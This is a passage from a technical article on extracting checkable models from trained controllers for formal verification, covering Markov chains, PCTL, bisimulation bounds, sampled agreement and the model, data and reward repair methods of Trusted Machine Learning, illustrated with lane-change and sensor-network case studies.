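# Extracting a trained model for formal verification: methods, losses and what carries over to deployment

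## What is trained, what is checked and what is deployed

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property in every case the statement covers. The proof has to be about a mathematical object, but training a machine-learning system directly produces only weights, code, logs and settings. Before a verifier (the program that searches for the proof) can start, someone has to obtain a mathematical object from the trained system or its training data, a step called extraction.

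In *Trusted Machine Learning for Probabilistic Models*, Ghosh, Lincoln and colleagues used example drives in a simulator to learn a controller for a car closing on a slower one in its lane. They required the car to change lane or reduce speed with probability above 0.99. A formally stated requirement like this is called a trust constraint. To check it, a verifier would receive a table of seven states, such as "moving to left lane", with a probability for each step from one state to another. The table does not include distances, steering angles or the second car.

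SRI International's patent *Systems and methods for machine learning using a trusted model* covers the same procedure of training, extracting, checking and repairing. It describes the lane-change table as one module of a larger controller, which triggers the module when the car gets too close to the vehicle ahead. The patent lists extraction as a single numbered step and explains only that it may include giving access to the model, portions of it or its parameters. This vagueness matters little here because the learning procedure already outputs a table of probabilities, which can be read off directly. A neural network has no such table, and several different things could be extracted instead.

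### What training leaves behind

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, worked on a neural controller for highway driving, and their project is a fair example of what such a project contains. They trained one network for up to 40,000 steps and kept the checkpoint (saved version) from step 22,000, which performed best. Separate code defines the architecture and rescales the inputs. For instance, positions are divided by five times the top speed, and the other car's position is measured relative to the controlled car. The network outputs three scores, and further code picks the highest and turns it into braking, idling or accelerating. The project also includes the simulator and its configuration, a traffic model that drives the other cars, a rule for drawing starting positions, and the reward maximised in training. When a network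 learns from recorded examples, a data set replaces the simulator.

At least four different "models" could come out of this pile:

- the bare network, a function from a vector of scaled numbers to three scores;
- the network with the rescaling in front and the choice of action behind, a function from positions and speeds to an action;
- a table of transition probabilities fitted to logs of the network driving;
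- the network joined to a separately written model of the traffic.

The network alone is not enough to check for collisions, because a collision involves another car. A table fitted to driving logs can be used to check for them, but the result holds only for the traffic in those logs. Prebet and colleagues' first network drove flawlessly in its own simulator, where cars ahead rarely brake hard. When the car ahead made an emergency stop and only the minimum guaranteed braking force was available, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. A table fitted to the first drives would therefore put the probability of a crash near zero, while one fitted to the emergency-stop runs would put it near one, even though the network's weights are the same.

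The *trained model* is the network or policy that training produces, including its weights and the code needed to run it. A policy is a rule that maps a system's observations to its actions. The *checked model* is the mathematical object that the verifier analyses. The *deployed system* is the trained model as it runs, together with its hardware, software, input processing and environment. In the lane-change example, the trained model and the checked model are the same, and the deployed system would be a car on a road.

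Extraction is necessary because the computation needed for verification grows too steeply for anyone to analyse the whole pipeline, and because parts of the pipeline have no formal semantics, or exact mathematical definition of what they compute (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, 2025). Nobody knows the environment's exact behaviour either, so somebody has to write it down or estimate it from data.

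### Proof, testing and counterexamples

Testing checks a system's behavior on chosen inputs, whereas verification makes a claim about all inputs in a set. For a neural network $f$, the usual question is whether $Q(f(x))$ holds for every input $x$ that satisfies $P(x)$, where $P$ is a precondition on the inputs and $Q$ is a postcondition on the outputs. A counterexample is an input that satisfies $P$ but whose output violates $Q$. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. $P$ describes every sensor reading within a small distance of the nominal one, and $Q$ requires the score for "forward" to stay below the higher of the scores for "left" and "right". According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and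 colleagues, 2025), tools in the field's annual competition receive this question as two files, one containing the network in the ONNX exchange format and the other containing the property.

Prebet and colleagues' second network passed its tests but failed verification. They retrained with more emergency braking in the traffic, ran the resulting network from 1,000 starting positions with a braking car ahead, and saw no crashes. That is decent evidence, since zero failures in 1,000 independent runs bounds the crash rate at about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, for starting positions drawn in the same way. The verifier then took 1.9 hours and returned 11,059 regions of inputs on which the network broke the safety condition. Simulations started from representative points in those regions produced 8,713 crashes with a braking car ahead and 4,852 in the default traffic. The two results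 are consistent because the tests sampled situations from the simulator's distribution, while the verifier searched the whole set that the precondition describes.

Counterexamples still need to be checked. In 221 of the simulated crashes, the car would have crashed even with emergency braking, which the mathematical proof had ruled out. This happened because the simulator's time steps were too coarse to compute the motion properly. With finer steps, the car no longer crashed under emergency braking, but in almost all of these cases it still crashed under the network's control.

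A verifier is *sound* if it never reports that the checked model has a property it lacks. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it answers every question it accepts with either a proof or a counterexample. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete because they compute with ranges instead of exact values. For example, if a program computes $y = x - x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, the answer is always 0, but a tool that tracks only ranges subtracts $[0,1]$ from $[0,1]$ and gets $[-1,1]$. It therefore can't prove that $y$ never exceeds 0.6 and has to answer "unknown". If it splits the input range in half and treats each half separately, it gets $[-0.5,0.5]$ both times, which proves the property.

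Modern network verifiers use the same method of splitting and bounding, with much tighter bounds. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially. Marzari and colleagues attribute this to the problem being NP-hard for networks built from piecewise-linear units, which means no known algorithm avoids such growth on all instances.

Soundness and completeness describe how a verifier's verdict relates to the model it checks. Neither covers the deployed system, so a sound verifier can prove a property that holds for the checked model but not for the deployed system.

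### Markov models and how to read a formula

A controller can pass a check on each decision and still reach an unsafe state over many steps, as Marzari and colleagues stress. Verifying sequences of decisions requires a model of how one situation leads to another, and the standard choice is a Markov model.

A Markov chain has a finite set of states, a starting state, and, for each state, a list of probabilities for the next one that depend only on the current state. Each state also has labels, such as "reduced speed", that formulas can refer to. A Markov decision process adds a choice of actions, so the probabilities depend on both the state and the action. Once a policy chooses the action in every state, the decision process becomes a Markov chain. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes how the tool COOL-MC builds this chain step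 by step. The tool starts in the initial state, queries the trained policy for an action, adds the states that action can lead to, and repeats the query in each of them.

A Markov chain can be obtained in two ways. Ghosh and colleagues estimated theirs from recorded drives. COOL-MC queries the policy itself, so the policy's choices don't have to be estimated. But someone has to supply the decision process, with a probability for every outcome of every action, and the result is only as accurate as those probabilities. Badings (2025) notes in a doctoral thesis that classical verification algorithms often rely on such a precise model.

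Constraints on Markov models are often written in PCTL, short for probabilistic computation tree logic. The lane-change constraint looks like this:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{>0.99}\,[\,F\,(\text{changedLane or reducedSpeed})\,]$$

The condition "changedLane or reducedSpeed" is true in some states and false in others. $F$ means "eventually", so the part in square brackets is true of any run that reaches a state where the condition is true. The outer part requires such runs to have a total probability above 0.99 from the starting state. Other formulas use "next" or "until" in place of "eventually", a different comparison sign, or a limit on the number of steps.

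The following chain is inferred from an equation in Ghosh and colleagues' paper and the weights of the example drives in the patent.

| State | Situation | Next state, with probability |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | Start: same lane, same speed | S1 0.49, S2 0.49, S3 0.02 |
| S1 | Moving to left lane | S5 0.89, S4 0.10, S3 0.01 |
| S2 | Moving to right lane | S6 0.78, S4 0.20, S3 0.02 |
| S3 | Still in lane at same speed | S4 0.90, S3 0.10 |
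| S4 | Same lane, reduced speed | constraint met |
| S5 | Moved to left lane | constraint met |
| S6 | Moved to right lane | constraint met |

The chain satisfies the formula because the probability is exactly 1, which is above the threshold. Every route ends in S4, S5 or S6, and S3 can only delay the car. The result would be the same for any non-zero probabilities on the same arrows, so it does not depend on the values estimated in training.

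The probabilities begin to matter once the formula has a deadline. The car changes lane or slows down within two steps with probability 0.9833, which fails the threshold of 0.99, and within three steps with probability 0.9983, which passes. *Model, Data and Reward Repair*, a later paper by Ghosh, Jha and colleagues, notes that a real controller would use time-bounded properties of this kind. An "eventually" property sets no limit on how long the car can take to react to a slow truck. Even a bounded property limits the time in seconds only if the length of a step is specified.

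### From the checked model to the road

Any argument from a verification result to a claim about a running system has the same three steps:

1. The checked model satisfies the constraint.
2. The checked model stands in a stated relation to the deployed system.
3. Therefore the deployed system satisfies the constraint.

The verifier provides the first step. The second step needs separate evidence, and the relation must be strong enough to preserve the particular constraint. This step is often omitted. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that in most publications on neural network verification, the verifier analyses a translated copy of the network, and the guarantee is implicitly assumed to extend to the original.

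Cordeiro and colleagues also describe the three proofs that a full argument would involve when the network is part of a larger program. Let $e$ be the code that turns real-world quantities into the network's input vector, $u$ the code that turns its output vector into a decision, and $s$ the program around them. The first proof shows that the network $f$ has some property stated in terms of vectors. The second shows that any network with that property makes $u \circ f \circ e$ (encode, run, decode) behave correctly in real-world terms. The third shows that the whole program is safe whenever that combination behaves correctly.

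The difference between a property of vectors and a property of real-world quantities has been called the embedding gap. The implementation gap is the difference between the network as verified, often with exact real numbers, and the network as executed, with rounded ones.

Prebet and colleagues wrote out their second step in full, which is rare. Using the theorem prover KeYmaera X, they proved that a car whose accelerations stay within certain limits never hits the car ahead in its lane, however long the trip. The network verifier then had to prove that the network's choices stay within those limits. To join the two results, they listed assumptions, including that the surrounding software translates scores into accelerations correctly, that the controller runs at least once every $T$ seconds, and that the car is behind the other one.

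Checking the list against the simulator revealed an unexpected mismatch in what the action "brake" does. In the written specification, "brake" slows the car down. In the simulator configuration that came with the case study, it lowers a target speed, so a car moving at speed 10 with a target of 20 responds by accelerating towards 15. A proof based on the specification could therefore have been correct without establishing anything about the simulated cars. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues warn that, in automated driving more generally, modelling errors can lead to a proof that a faulty controller is safe.

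Prebet and colleagues switched the simulator to a different set of actions and trained a new network. They acknowledge that they could instead have kept the original actions and written a different mathematical model. They based the choice on the specification document, but note that such a document may not always exist.

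## When a result about one model holds for another

A checked model stands in for an original, such as a trained network, a policy or the running system. A proof about the checked model applies to the original only if the two are related in a way that preserves the proved property. Extraction methods provide four kinds of relation.

| Relation | What it requires | What carries over to the original |
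|---|---|---|
| Exact equivalence | The two models behave identically in every respect that the constraint can mention | Proofs and counterexamples |
| Inclusion | Every behaviour of the original is also a behaviour of the checked model, which may have more | Proofs that something never happens, but counterexamples only after a check on the original |
| Bounded distance | Outputs or transition probabilities differ by at most a known amount | Proofs with enough margin to absorb the difference |
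| Sampled agreement | The models agreed on inputs drawn at random | A limit on the rate of disagreement, for inputs drawn in the same way |

### Exact equivalence and bisimulation

Two networks are equivalent on a set of inputs if they return the same output for every input in the set. For example, merging two consecutive linear layers into one produces an equivalent network in exact arithmetic, although rounding can introduce small differences. If a verifier proves or refutes a property of one network's outputs on that set, the result also holds for any equivalent network.

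Markov chains need a more careful definition, because two chains can behave identically without having the same number of states. The standard notion is bisimulation. Let $P(s)(C)$ be the probability of moving from state $s$ into the set of states $C$ in one step. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) defines a bisimulation as a way of sorting states into classes so that any two states $s$ and $t$ in the same class have the same labels, and $P(s)(C) = P(t)(C)$ for every class $C$. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation puts them in the same class. To compare two chains, one treats them as a single larger chain and checks whether their starting states are bisimilar. Bisimilar states satisfy the same PCTL formulas, so a model checker can merge each class into one state and check the smaller chain.

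The lane-change chain from the previous section can be reduced in this way. Suppose the only label is "constraint met", which is true in S4, S5 and S6, and suppose the car never leaves these three states. They are then bisimilar, and merging them leaves a five-state chain that gives the same answer to the lane-change formula. But the smaller chain doesn't distinguish changing lane from slowing down, so it can't show how often the car changes lane. Whether two models count as equivalent depends on the chosen labels. S1 and S2 have to stay separate even with this single label, because the car meets the constraint on the next step with probability 0.99 from S1 and 0.98 from S2.

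Two states can also produce every sequence of labels with the same probability without being bisimilar. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, give an example in which states $s_1$ and $s_2$ both produce the sequences $a, a, b$ and $a, a, c$ with probability one half each. The chain makes its random choice on the second step from $s_1$ and on the first step from $s_2$. The PCTL formula "the next state is certain to be one from which $b$ follows with probability 0.5" is therefore true of $s_1$ and false of $s_2$. States with equal run probabilities agree on a constraint like the lane-change one, which contains a single probability, but they may disagree on constraints that place one probability inside another.

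### Inclusion of all behaviours

A simpler model that includes every behaviour of the original, and possibly others, is a *sound abstraction* of it. For example, suppose a car slows from speed 10 by one unit per step until it stops. An abstraction could have two states, "moving" and "stopped", with arrows from moving to moving, moving to stopped, and stopped to stopped. It is sound because every run of the car follows these arrows.

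The abstraction has no arrow from stopped to moving, so a verifier can prove that, in the abstraction, the car never sets off again once it has stopped. The proof carries over to the car itself because every run of the car is also a run of the abstraction.

Counterexamples are less reliable. If the verifier checks whether the car always stops, it will find a run of the abstraction that stays in "moving" for ever. The real car has no such run, since it stops after ten steps. A counterexample that exists only in the abstraction is called spurious. One can test for this by trying to reproduce the counterexample on the original and, if that fails, refine the abstraction, for instance by splitting "moving" into ten separate speeds.

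A proof that something good *can* happen doesn't carry over either, because the good run it relies on may be one that the abstraction added. Suppose a second car has a brake fault and keeps rolling after slowing to speed 3. The two-state model is a sound abstraction of this car too, and in the model the car can stop, because there is an arrow from moving to stopped, but the faulty car never follows that arrow.

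The claim that something good *always* happens eventually carries over from the abstraction to the original if the abstraction includes all the original's complete runs, because it is a claim about every run. The difficulty is proving it for the abstraction, since abstractions tend to add runs in which the good thing never happens, as the two-state model does.

The range-based network verifiers from the previous section also rely on inclusion, since the ranges they compute contain every output the network can produce. Marzari and colleagues describe how such a verifier can refute a property without finding a specific counterexample. If everything in the computed range is unsafe, the real outputs must be unsafe too.

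When a constraint is probabilistic, an abstraction that leaves some choices open gives a range of probabilities. Suppose the probability of a collision in the abstraction lies between 0.001 and 0.02, depending on how those choices are resolved. The original model's collision probability then lies in the same range, so the model meets a limit of 0.05 but may or may not meet a limit of 0.01.

### Bounded distance and the margin rule

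Sometimes the checked model is neither equivalent to the original nor an abstraction of it, but is provably close. Let $f$ be the original network and $g$ the checked one, and suppose that for every input in some region, each output of $g$ is within $\delta$ of the same output of $f$. If $g$ scores action $a$ above action $b$ by a margin of $m$, then

$$f_a - f_b \;\ge\; (g_a - \delta) - (g_b + \delta) \;=\; m - 2\delta.$$

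If each of $g$'s scores is within $\delta = 0.1$ of the original model $f$'s, and $g$'s margin is $m = 0.3$, then $f$'s margin is at least 0.1. If $g$ gives two actions scores of 0.8 and 0.5, $f$'s scores could be as close as 0.7 and 0.6, so $f$ still chooses the same action. If $g$'s margin were only 0.15, $f$ could choose the other action.

To use this rule, one strengthens the property before verifying it. For the robot facing an obstacle, the verifier would have to prove that the score for "forward" stays more than $2\delta$ below the higher of the other two. This stronger property is harder to prove for $g$, but proving it establishes the original property for $f$.

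The rule can't show that two networks choose the same action everywhere. A network's scores normally vary continuously with its inputs, so wherever $g$ switches from one action to another, its margin passes through zero, and $f$ may switch at a slightly different place. The rule is useful for properties about regions well away from these switching points. It also requires a $\delta$ that holds for the whole region, and the largest difference observed on test inputs is only a lower bound on it.

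### How small transition errors grow

For Markov models, the size of the error also depends on how long the system runs. Consider a system that waits in one state until it either succeeds or fails. On each step it succeeds with probability 0.001, fails with probability 0.001 and otherwise keeps waiting. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the probability of eventual success is 0.5. Now move 0.0009 from failure to success. The system succeeds with probability 0.0019 per step and fails with probability 0.0001, so the probability of eventual success is

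$$\frac{0.0019}{0.0019 + 0.0001} = 0.95.$$

A change of less than one in a thousand in each transition changed the answer by 0.45, because the system waits 500 steps on average and the change affects each step: $500 \times 0.0009 = 0.45$.

Stating this in general requires an approximate form of bisimulation. Following Spork and colleagues, take a relation $R$ between states that is symmetric and relates every state to itself. It is an $\varepsilon$-bisimulation if any two related states $s$ and $t$ have the same labels and, for every set of states $A$,

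$$P(s)(A) \;\le\; P(t)(R(A)) + \varepsilon,$$

where $R(A)$ is the set of states related to some state in $A$. In other words, whatever $s$ can do next, $t$ can do something closely similar with a probability at most $\varepsilon$ lower. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, this is ordinary bisimilarity. In the reduced lane-change chain, S1 and S2 are related with $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

Two results show how far apart $\varepsilon$-bisimilar states can be:

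- For any property of the first $k$ steps, the probabilities differ by at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$, which is never more than $k\varepsilon$. Bian and Abate proved this, and also showed that no smaller bound holds in general.
- For reaching a goal with no deadline, the probabilities differ by at most $\varepsilon$ times the expected number of steps until the chain reaches either the goal or a state from which the goal is unreachable. This bound comes from earlier work in control theory, and Spork and colleagues showed that a chain of the same form as the waiting example attains it exactly.

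A probabilistic constraint carries over to the true chain if the model meets it by a margin at least as large as the error given by the bound for deadlines. The lane-change chain meets its constraint within three steps with probability 0.9983, which is 0.0083 above the threshold of 0.99. If the true chain is $\varepsilon$-bisimilar to it with $\varepsilon$ no larger than 0.0027, the three-step error is at most 0.0081, so the true chain also meets the threshold. For constraints with one probability nested inside another, *Sound approximate and asymptotic probabilistic bisimulations for PCTL* (2021) proves a similar result, with an error that grows linearly with the number of steps.

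The bound without a deadline requires states that can't reach the goal to have their own label, so that the relation never pairs one of them with a state that can. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*, show what can happen otherwise. One coin always lands on heads, and another lands on tails with probability $\varepsilon$ on each toss. If each coin is tossed repeatedly until it lands on tails, the probability of eventually seeing tails is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, however small. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the two are bisimilar and a model checker would merge them.

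This matters when the probabilities come from data, because an estimate of zero may stand for a small positive number. Two states can then be exactly equivalent in the estimated chain but completely different in the system it describes. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) studies a standard distance between two states, defined as the probability that runs from them ever show different labels when paired to match as well as possible. In one example, the distance is 0.05 when the transition probabilities are exact and jumps to 1 under any perturbation of a certain kind, however slight. The paper also gives a polynomial-time algorithm that identifies the pairs of states at risk of such jumps, so checking for them before merging states is feasible.

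Anyone relying on approximate bisimulation should also check which definition a paper uses. Several papers use a weaker one that compares probabilities only for sets closed under the relation, meaning sets that contain every state related to any of their members. Bian and Abate built a chain of states $t_0, \dots, t_N$ in which each state differs from its neighbour by at most $\varepsilon$, but $t_0$ and $t_N$ behave in opposite ways. A closed set must contain all of these states or none. The weaker definition therefore treats a state that moves to $t_0$ and one that moves to $t_N$ as close, even though two steps later one has certainly reached the goal and the other certainly hasn't. The stronger definition rules this out. Its tolerances add up along a chain of comparisons, so a project that simplifies a model in three stages with a tolerance of 0.01 each must allow for 0.03 in total.

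General bounds of this kind are often pessimistic. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) calls the practical use of its own bounds questionable because they tend to overstate the error. The same approach extends to simplified models that a neural network learns from a policy's runs. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) derives bounds for these models from measurable training losses.

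### Testing a published claim about path probabilities

Ghosh and colleagues rely on a much stronger claim than these bounds support. When their learned model violates a constraint, they repair it by adding a matrix $Z$ of small changes to the transition probabilities. Their Proposition 1 states that the original and repaired models are $\varepsilon$-bisimilar, with $\varepsilon$ at most the largest value in $Z$. They take this to mean that any path probability in the repaired model is within $\varepsilon$ of the corresponding one in the original.

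A path of 100 steps is enough to test the explanation. Suppose a car stays in its lane with probability 0.99 on each step and otherwise leaves it, so that it completes all 100 steps with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. If a repair raises the probability per step to 0.999, the car completes the path with probability $0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$. The largest value in $Z$ is 0.009, but the path probabilities differ by 0.54, about sixty times as much. This is consistent with the two models being $\varepsilon$-bisimilar, since Bian and Abate's bound allows a difference of up to 0.595 here. The explanation's error is in the step from $\varepsilon$-bisimilarity to path probabilities.

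The proposition comes from *Model Repair for Probabilistic Systems* (Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues), which states only that the models are $\varepsilon$-bisimilar and doesn't mention path probabilities. The one-line proof refers to a definition from 1990. Under the definition given above, the proposition itself can fail when a repair changes many transitions at once. If a repair raises the probabilities of ten transitions out of a state by 0.001 each and lowers ten others by the same amount, the largest value in $Z$ is 0.001. But the total probability of the ten raised transitions rises by 0.01, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least 0.01 if the destinations all have different labels.

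This does not affect the proof that the repaired model satisfies its constraint, because the method requires the repaired model itself to satisfy it. But it removes the assurance that the rest of the model's behaviour stays almost the same, so a property that held before the repair and was not rechecked may no longer hold. For the lane-change controller the risk is small, since the car nearly always finishes within three steps and the difference over three steps is at most $3\varepsilon$. For a controller that runs for thousands of steps, the claim gives almost no assurance.

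### Agreement on samples

Often the only evidence that a simpler model matches the original is that the two agreed on every input tested. Suppose both models choose the same action on each of 20,000 inputs drawn independently from some distribution. If the true rate of disagreement were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{20000}$, which is below 5 per cent when $p$ exceeds about 0.00015. We can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the models disagree on at most about 0.015 per cent of inputs from that distribution.

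The inputs have to be independent. Consecutive camera frames from one drive are nearly identical, so 20,000 frames from twenty drives are much weaker evidence than 20,000 independent frames. A low disagreement rate per decision can also add up. A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so a rate of 0.015 per cent means about five disagreements an hour. Each one may lead to situations that the samples never covered, which is a particular problem for decision trees that imitate a network.

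Suppose two controllers, the checked model and the original, agree on every input except one combination of sensor readings. In that case there is an obstacle ahead, and the checked model brakes while the original accelerates. If the combination comes up once in a billion inputs, a sample of 20,000 has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of including it. A verifier can correctly prove that the checked model brakes for every obstacle, even though the original does not. A larger sample can't rule out such a difference unless it covers every possible input.

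Many trust constraints are probabilistic. If the constraint is that the car collides on fewer than 1 per cent of trips, a mistake on one input in a billion may hardly matter. To see why, suppose two controllers drive the car through the same random events. Their runs are identical until the controllers first disagree, so the probability of a collision, or of anything else that can happen during a run, differs between them by at most the probability that a run contains a disagreement. Bian and Abate prove the corresponding result for Markov chains. If the probability of every set of $k$-step runs differs between two chains by at most some amount, then so does the probability of any property of runs with a deadline of $k$ steps.

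The comparison therefore has to cover whole runs. Suppose someone runs the original on 20,000 independent trips, compares its choice with the checked model's at every step, and finds no disagreement. With 95 per cent confidence, the two models disagree on at most 0.015 per cent of such trips. If the verifier has shown that the checked model collides on 0.8 per cent of trips in the same environment, the original collides on at most 0.815 per cent, which is within the 1 per cent limit.

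The argument works only if the constraint's limit is much larger than the sampling error. If the constraint allowed one collision per million trips, it would take about three million trips without a disagreement just to reduce the sampling error to that limit, and this would leave no room for the checked model's own collisions. The argument also doesn't apply to a constraint that covers every input, such as "always brake for an obstacle".

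Finally, the sampled trips have to resemble the trips after deployment. A one-in-a-billion sensor reading becomes common if a sensor gets stuck on it or someone produces it deliberately, and ordinary changes in traffic can also make a rare reading common. A simpler model could have agreed with Prebet and colleagues' first network on every ordinary trip and still braked correctly in the emergency stops where that network crashed.

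## Checking trust constraints on a Markov model of learned behaviour

Between 2016 and 2018, Ghosh and colleagues published Trusted Machine Learning, a procedure for training, checking and repairing a model. The user estimates a Markov model from recorded runs and checks it against a constraint. If the check fails, the user repairs the model or the reward that produced its policy, and repairs the data only if that doesn't work. All of these repairs change the checked model, but some don't change the system it describes.

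### From recorded runs to a probability

The user chooses the states in advance, and the transition probabilities come from the recorded runs. If the runs contain $n_i$ steps out of state $i$, and $n_{ij}$ of them lead to state $j$, the maximum-likelihood estimate of that transition's probability is $n_{ij}/n_i$. A probabilistic model checker (Ghosh and colleagues used PRISM) then computes how likely the chain is to do what the constraint describes.

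The lane-change chain passed its original constraint, so they tried a harder one, that the car must eventually slow down with probability above 0.8. One can compute the actual probability by hand by removing intermediate states one at a time. When a state $s$ disappears, the direct step from $a$ to $b$ gains

$$\frac{P(a,s)\,P(s,b)}{1-P(s,s)},$$

where the denominator accounts for time spent waiting in $s$. Removing S3 (still in lane at the same speed) adds $0.02 \times 0.90/(1-0.10) = 0.02$ to the step from the start to S4 (reduced speed). It also raises the step to S4 from 0.10 to 0.11 for a car moving left, and from 0.20 to 0.22 for a car moving right. The probability of ever slowing down is therefore

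$$0.02 + 0.49 \times 0.11 + 0.49 \times 0.22 = 0.1817,$$

so the chain fails badly.

The same elimination works if some of the probabilities are unknowns. It then produces a fraction of two polynomials, and the constraint becomes an inequality on that fraction. This technique, parametric model checking, lets an ordinary numerical optimiser search for a repair.

### Repairing the model

Model repair adds a matrix $Z$ of corrections to the matrix $P$ of transition probabilities and looks for the smallest corrections that work:

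$$\min_Z \sum_{i,j} Z_{ij}^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad M_Z \models \varphi, \qquad \sum_j Z_{ij} = 0 \text{ for every } i.$$

Here $M_Z$ is the corrected model, and $M_Z \models \varphi$ means it satisfies the constraint $\varphi$. A further condition prevents the repair from creating or deleting transitions. The user decides which entries of $Z$ may differ from zero.

For the slowing-down constraint, Ghosh and colleagues allowed two corrections, $p$ and $q$, and obtained the probability $0.1817 + 1.67p + 0.98q - 2pq$. The optimiser returned $p = 0.3609$ and $q = 0.0601$, which brings the probability to 0.8 up to rounding. The polynomial fits a chain in which $p$ is subtracted from each of the two initial lane-change probabilities and added to the probability of staying in lane, while $q$ is subtracted from the probability of completing a lane change. If so, the probability that the car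 begins by staying in its lane rises from 0.02 to 0.74. This amounts to a different driving style, although Ghosh and colleagues describe repairs as small perturbations. The optimiser only finds the smallest repair that works, so a user who wants a limit on its size has to add one.

Because this kind of repair cannot add or remove transitions, it cannot bring the collision probability to exactly zero if a reachable state has a transition to a collision. SRI International's patent allows broader changes, including splitting states and adding or removing transitions.

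Size is another obstacle. According to Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues, in *A Greedy Approach for the Efficient Repair of Stochastic Models*, the polynomial fractions become so complex that this approach only suits small models with a few parameters. They propose a greedy alternative:

1. Compute the probability of reaching an unsafe state from every state.
2. Pick a state and shift some of its outgoing probability towards safer successors.
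3. Repeat until the model meets its limit or no such shift remains.

A repair step provably never raises the danger from any state, but the method does not guarantee the smallest repair. It was also tested on a robot controller obtained by reinforcement learning.

### The sensor network

The second case study of Ghosh and colleagues is a wireless sensor network, a three-by-three grid of nodes that pass messages towards a base station. A node that receives a message either ignores it or considers forwarding it, and a forwarding attempt may fail. The probabilities come from routing traces. The constraint limits the number of forwarding attempts needed to bring a message from the far corner to the node next to the base station. In PRISM's notation this limit applies to the average, so an individual message may exceed it.

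The learned model met a limit of 100 attempts without repair but failed a limit of 40. Model repair met the limit of 40 by lowering the probability of ignoring a message by 0.045 for nodes in the rows nearest the field and nearest the base station, and by 0.04 for the others. With the first correction, a node that ignored half its messages would ignore 45.5 per cent instead. For a limit of 19, the optimiser found the repair problem infeasible. This result applies only to repairs that adjust these two corrections, since the probability of a successful forward stayed fixed.

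After the successful repair, the model describes nodes that ignore fewer messages, but the nodes in the network behave as before. If they ignore messages because of a power-saving setting, an engineer can change the setting, measure the new probabilities and check the model again. If the cause is flat batteries or radio interference, the repaired model is at best a target for new hardware.

A Markov model can also be the controller itself. If software draws the car's next manoeuvre from the model's table of probabilities, repairing the table directly changes how the car drives. In the lane-change chain, the controller sets the probability of starting a lane change, but the probability of completing one presumably also depends on the other cars. Ghosh and colleagues leave it to the user to say which transitions are controllable, and much of the method's value depends on that choice.

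### Repairing the data

Data repair leaves the training procedure alone and changes what goes into it. Suppose that run $k$ contains $n_k(i,j)$ steps from $i$ to $j$, and give it a weight $w_k$, with 1 for keeping the run and 0 for dropping it. The estimated probabilities become

$$P_{ij}(w) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, n_k(i,j)}{\sum_k w_k \sum_{j'} n_k(i,j')},$$

and the problem is to keep as much data as possible:

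$$\max_w \sum_k w_k^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad M_w \models \varphi.$$

Each estimate is a ratio of polynomials in the weights, so parametric model checking can be used again. In practice, the optimiser returns fractional weights, which is equivalent to keeping a fraction of the runs of each type.

This is how Ghosh and colleagues reached the limit of 19 attempts. In the original traces, 40 per cent of forwarding attempts succeeded. The repair gave the failures a weight of 0.00001 relative to the successes, so the estimated forwarding probability became

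$$\frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.00001} > 0.9999.$$

At two nodes, it also weighted the messages that the node took up about 18.8 times as heavily as those the node ignored. This cut the estimated probability of ignoring a message from 0.5 to about 0.05. Overall, the reweighting is equivalent to dropping practically every failed forward from the data, along with about 95 per cent of the ignored messages at those two nodes.

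Data repair succeeded where model repair had failed partly because it could change the forwarding probability, which model repair had held fixed. But if the traces are accurate, the nodes that produced them still forward 40 per cent of the time, so the constraint holds for a model of a network that nobody has observed.

SRI International's patent gives a smaller example that shows the effect clearly. The constraint is that the lane-change car should slow down with probability below 0.1, and the data consist of eight types of drive. The repair keeps all the drives with a completed lane change. It drops 82 per cent of those in which the car starts to move left and then slows down, and nearly all of four other types in which the car slows down or has not yet finished changing lane. The probability of slowing down is then 0.098. (The patent gives the left-then-slow drives ten times the weight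 that the chain's own probabilities imply. This is apparently a slip, so the example is a better guide to the mechanism than to the amounts.) The patent adds that no repair exists unless the user may drop at least 20 per cent of the data.

Ghosh and colleagues intend data repair to identify and remove corrupt records from noisy data, and the user can protect records known to be reliable. If the removed traces are false, the repaired model is closer to the truth than the original.

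The optimiser chooses traces for their effect on the constraint, and a true record of a failure hurts the constraint as much as a false one. For the reply to work here, someone would have to show that almost all the recorded forwarding failures and most of the recorded ignored messages never happened, while the recorded successes did. The evidence would have to be independent of the constraint, such as a second log or a known fault in the recorder. New measurements would also help and would take little effort. Ten new forwarding attempts would all succeed only about once in 10,000 runs if the true forwarding probability were 0.4, but almost always if it were above 0.9999. The case study includes no such test.

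### Repairing the reward

Reward repair applies when the policy comes from maximising a reward that was itself learned from demonstrations. Ghosh and colleagues assume that the reward of a state is a weighted sum of its features, $\theta^{\mathsf T} f(s)$. A run $U$ then has a probability $P(U)$ proportional to $\exp(\text{total reward})$ times the probability of its transitions. They look for a distribution $Q$ over runs that stays as close as possible to $P$, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, while satisfying a set of rules $\varphi_l$. Leaving out the sum over a rule's individual instances, the solution is

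$$Q(U) = \frac{1}{C}\, P(U) \exp\Big(-\sum_l \lambda_l\,[1-\varphi_l(U)]\Big),$$

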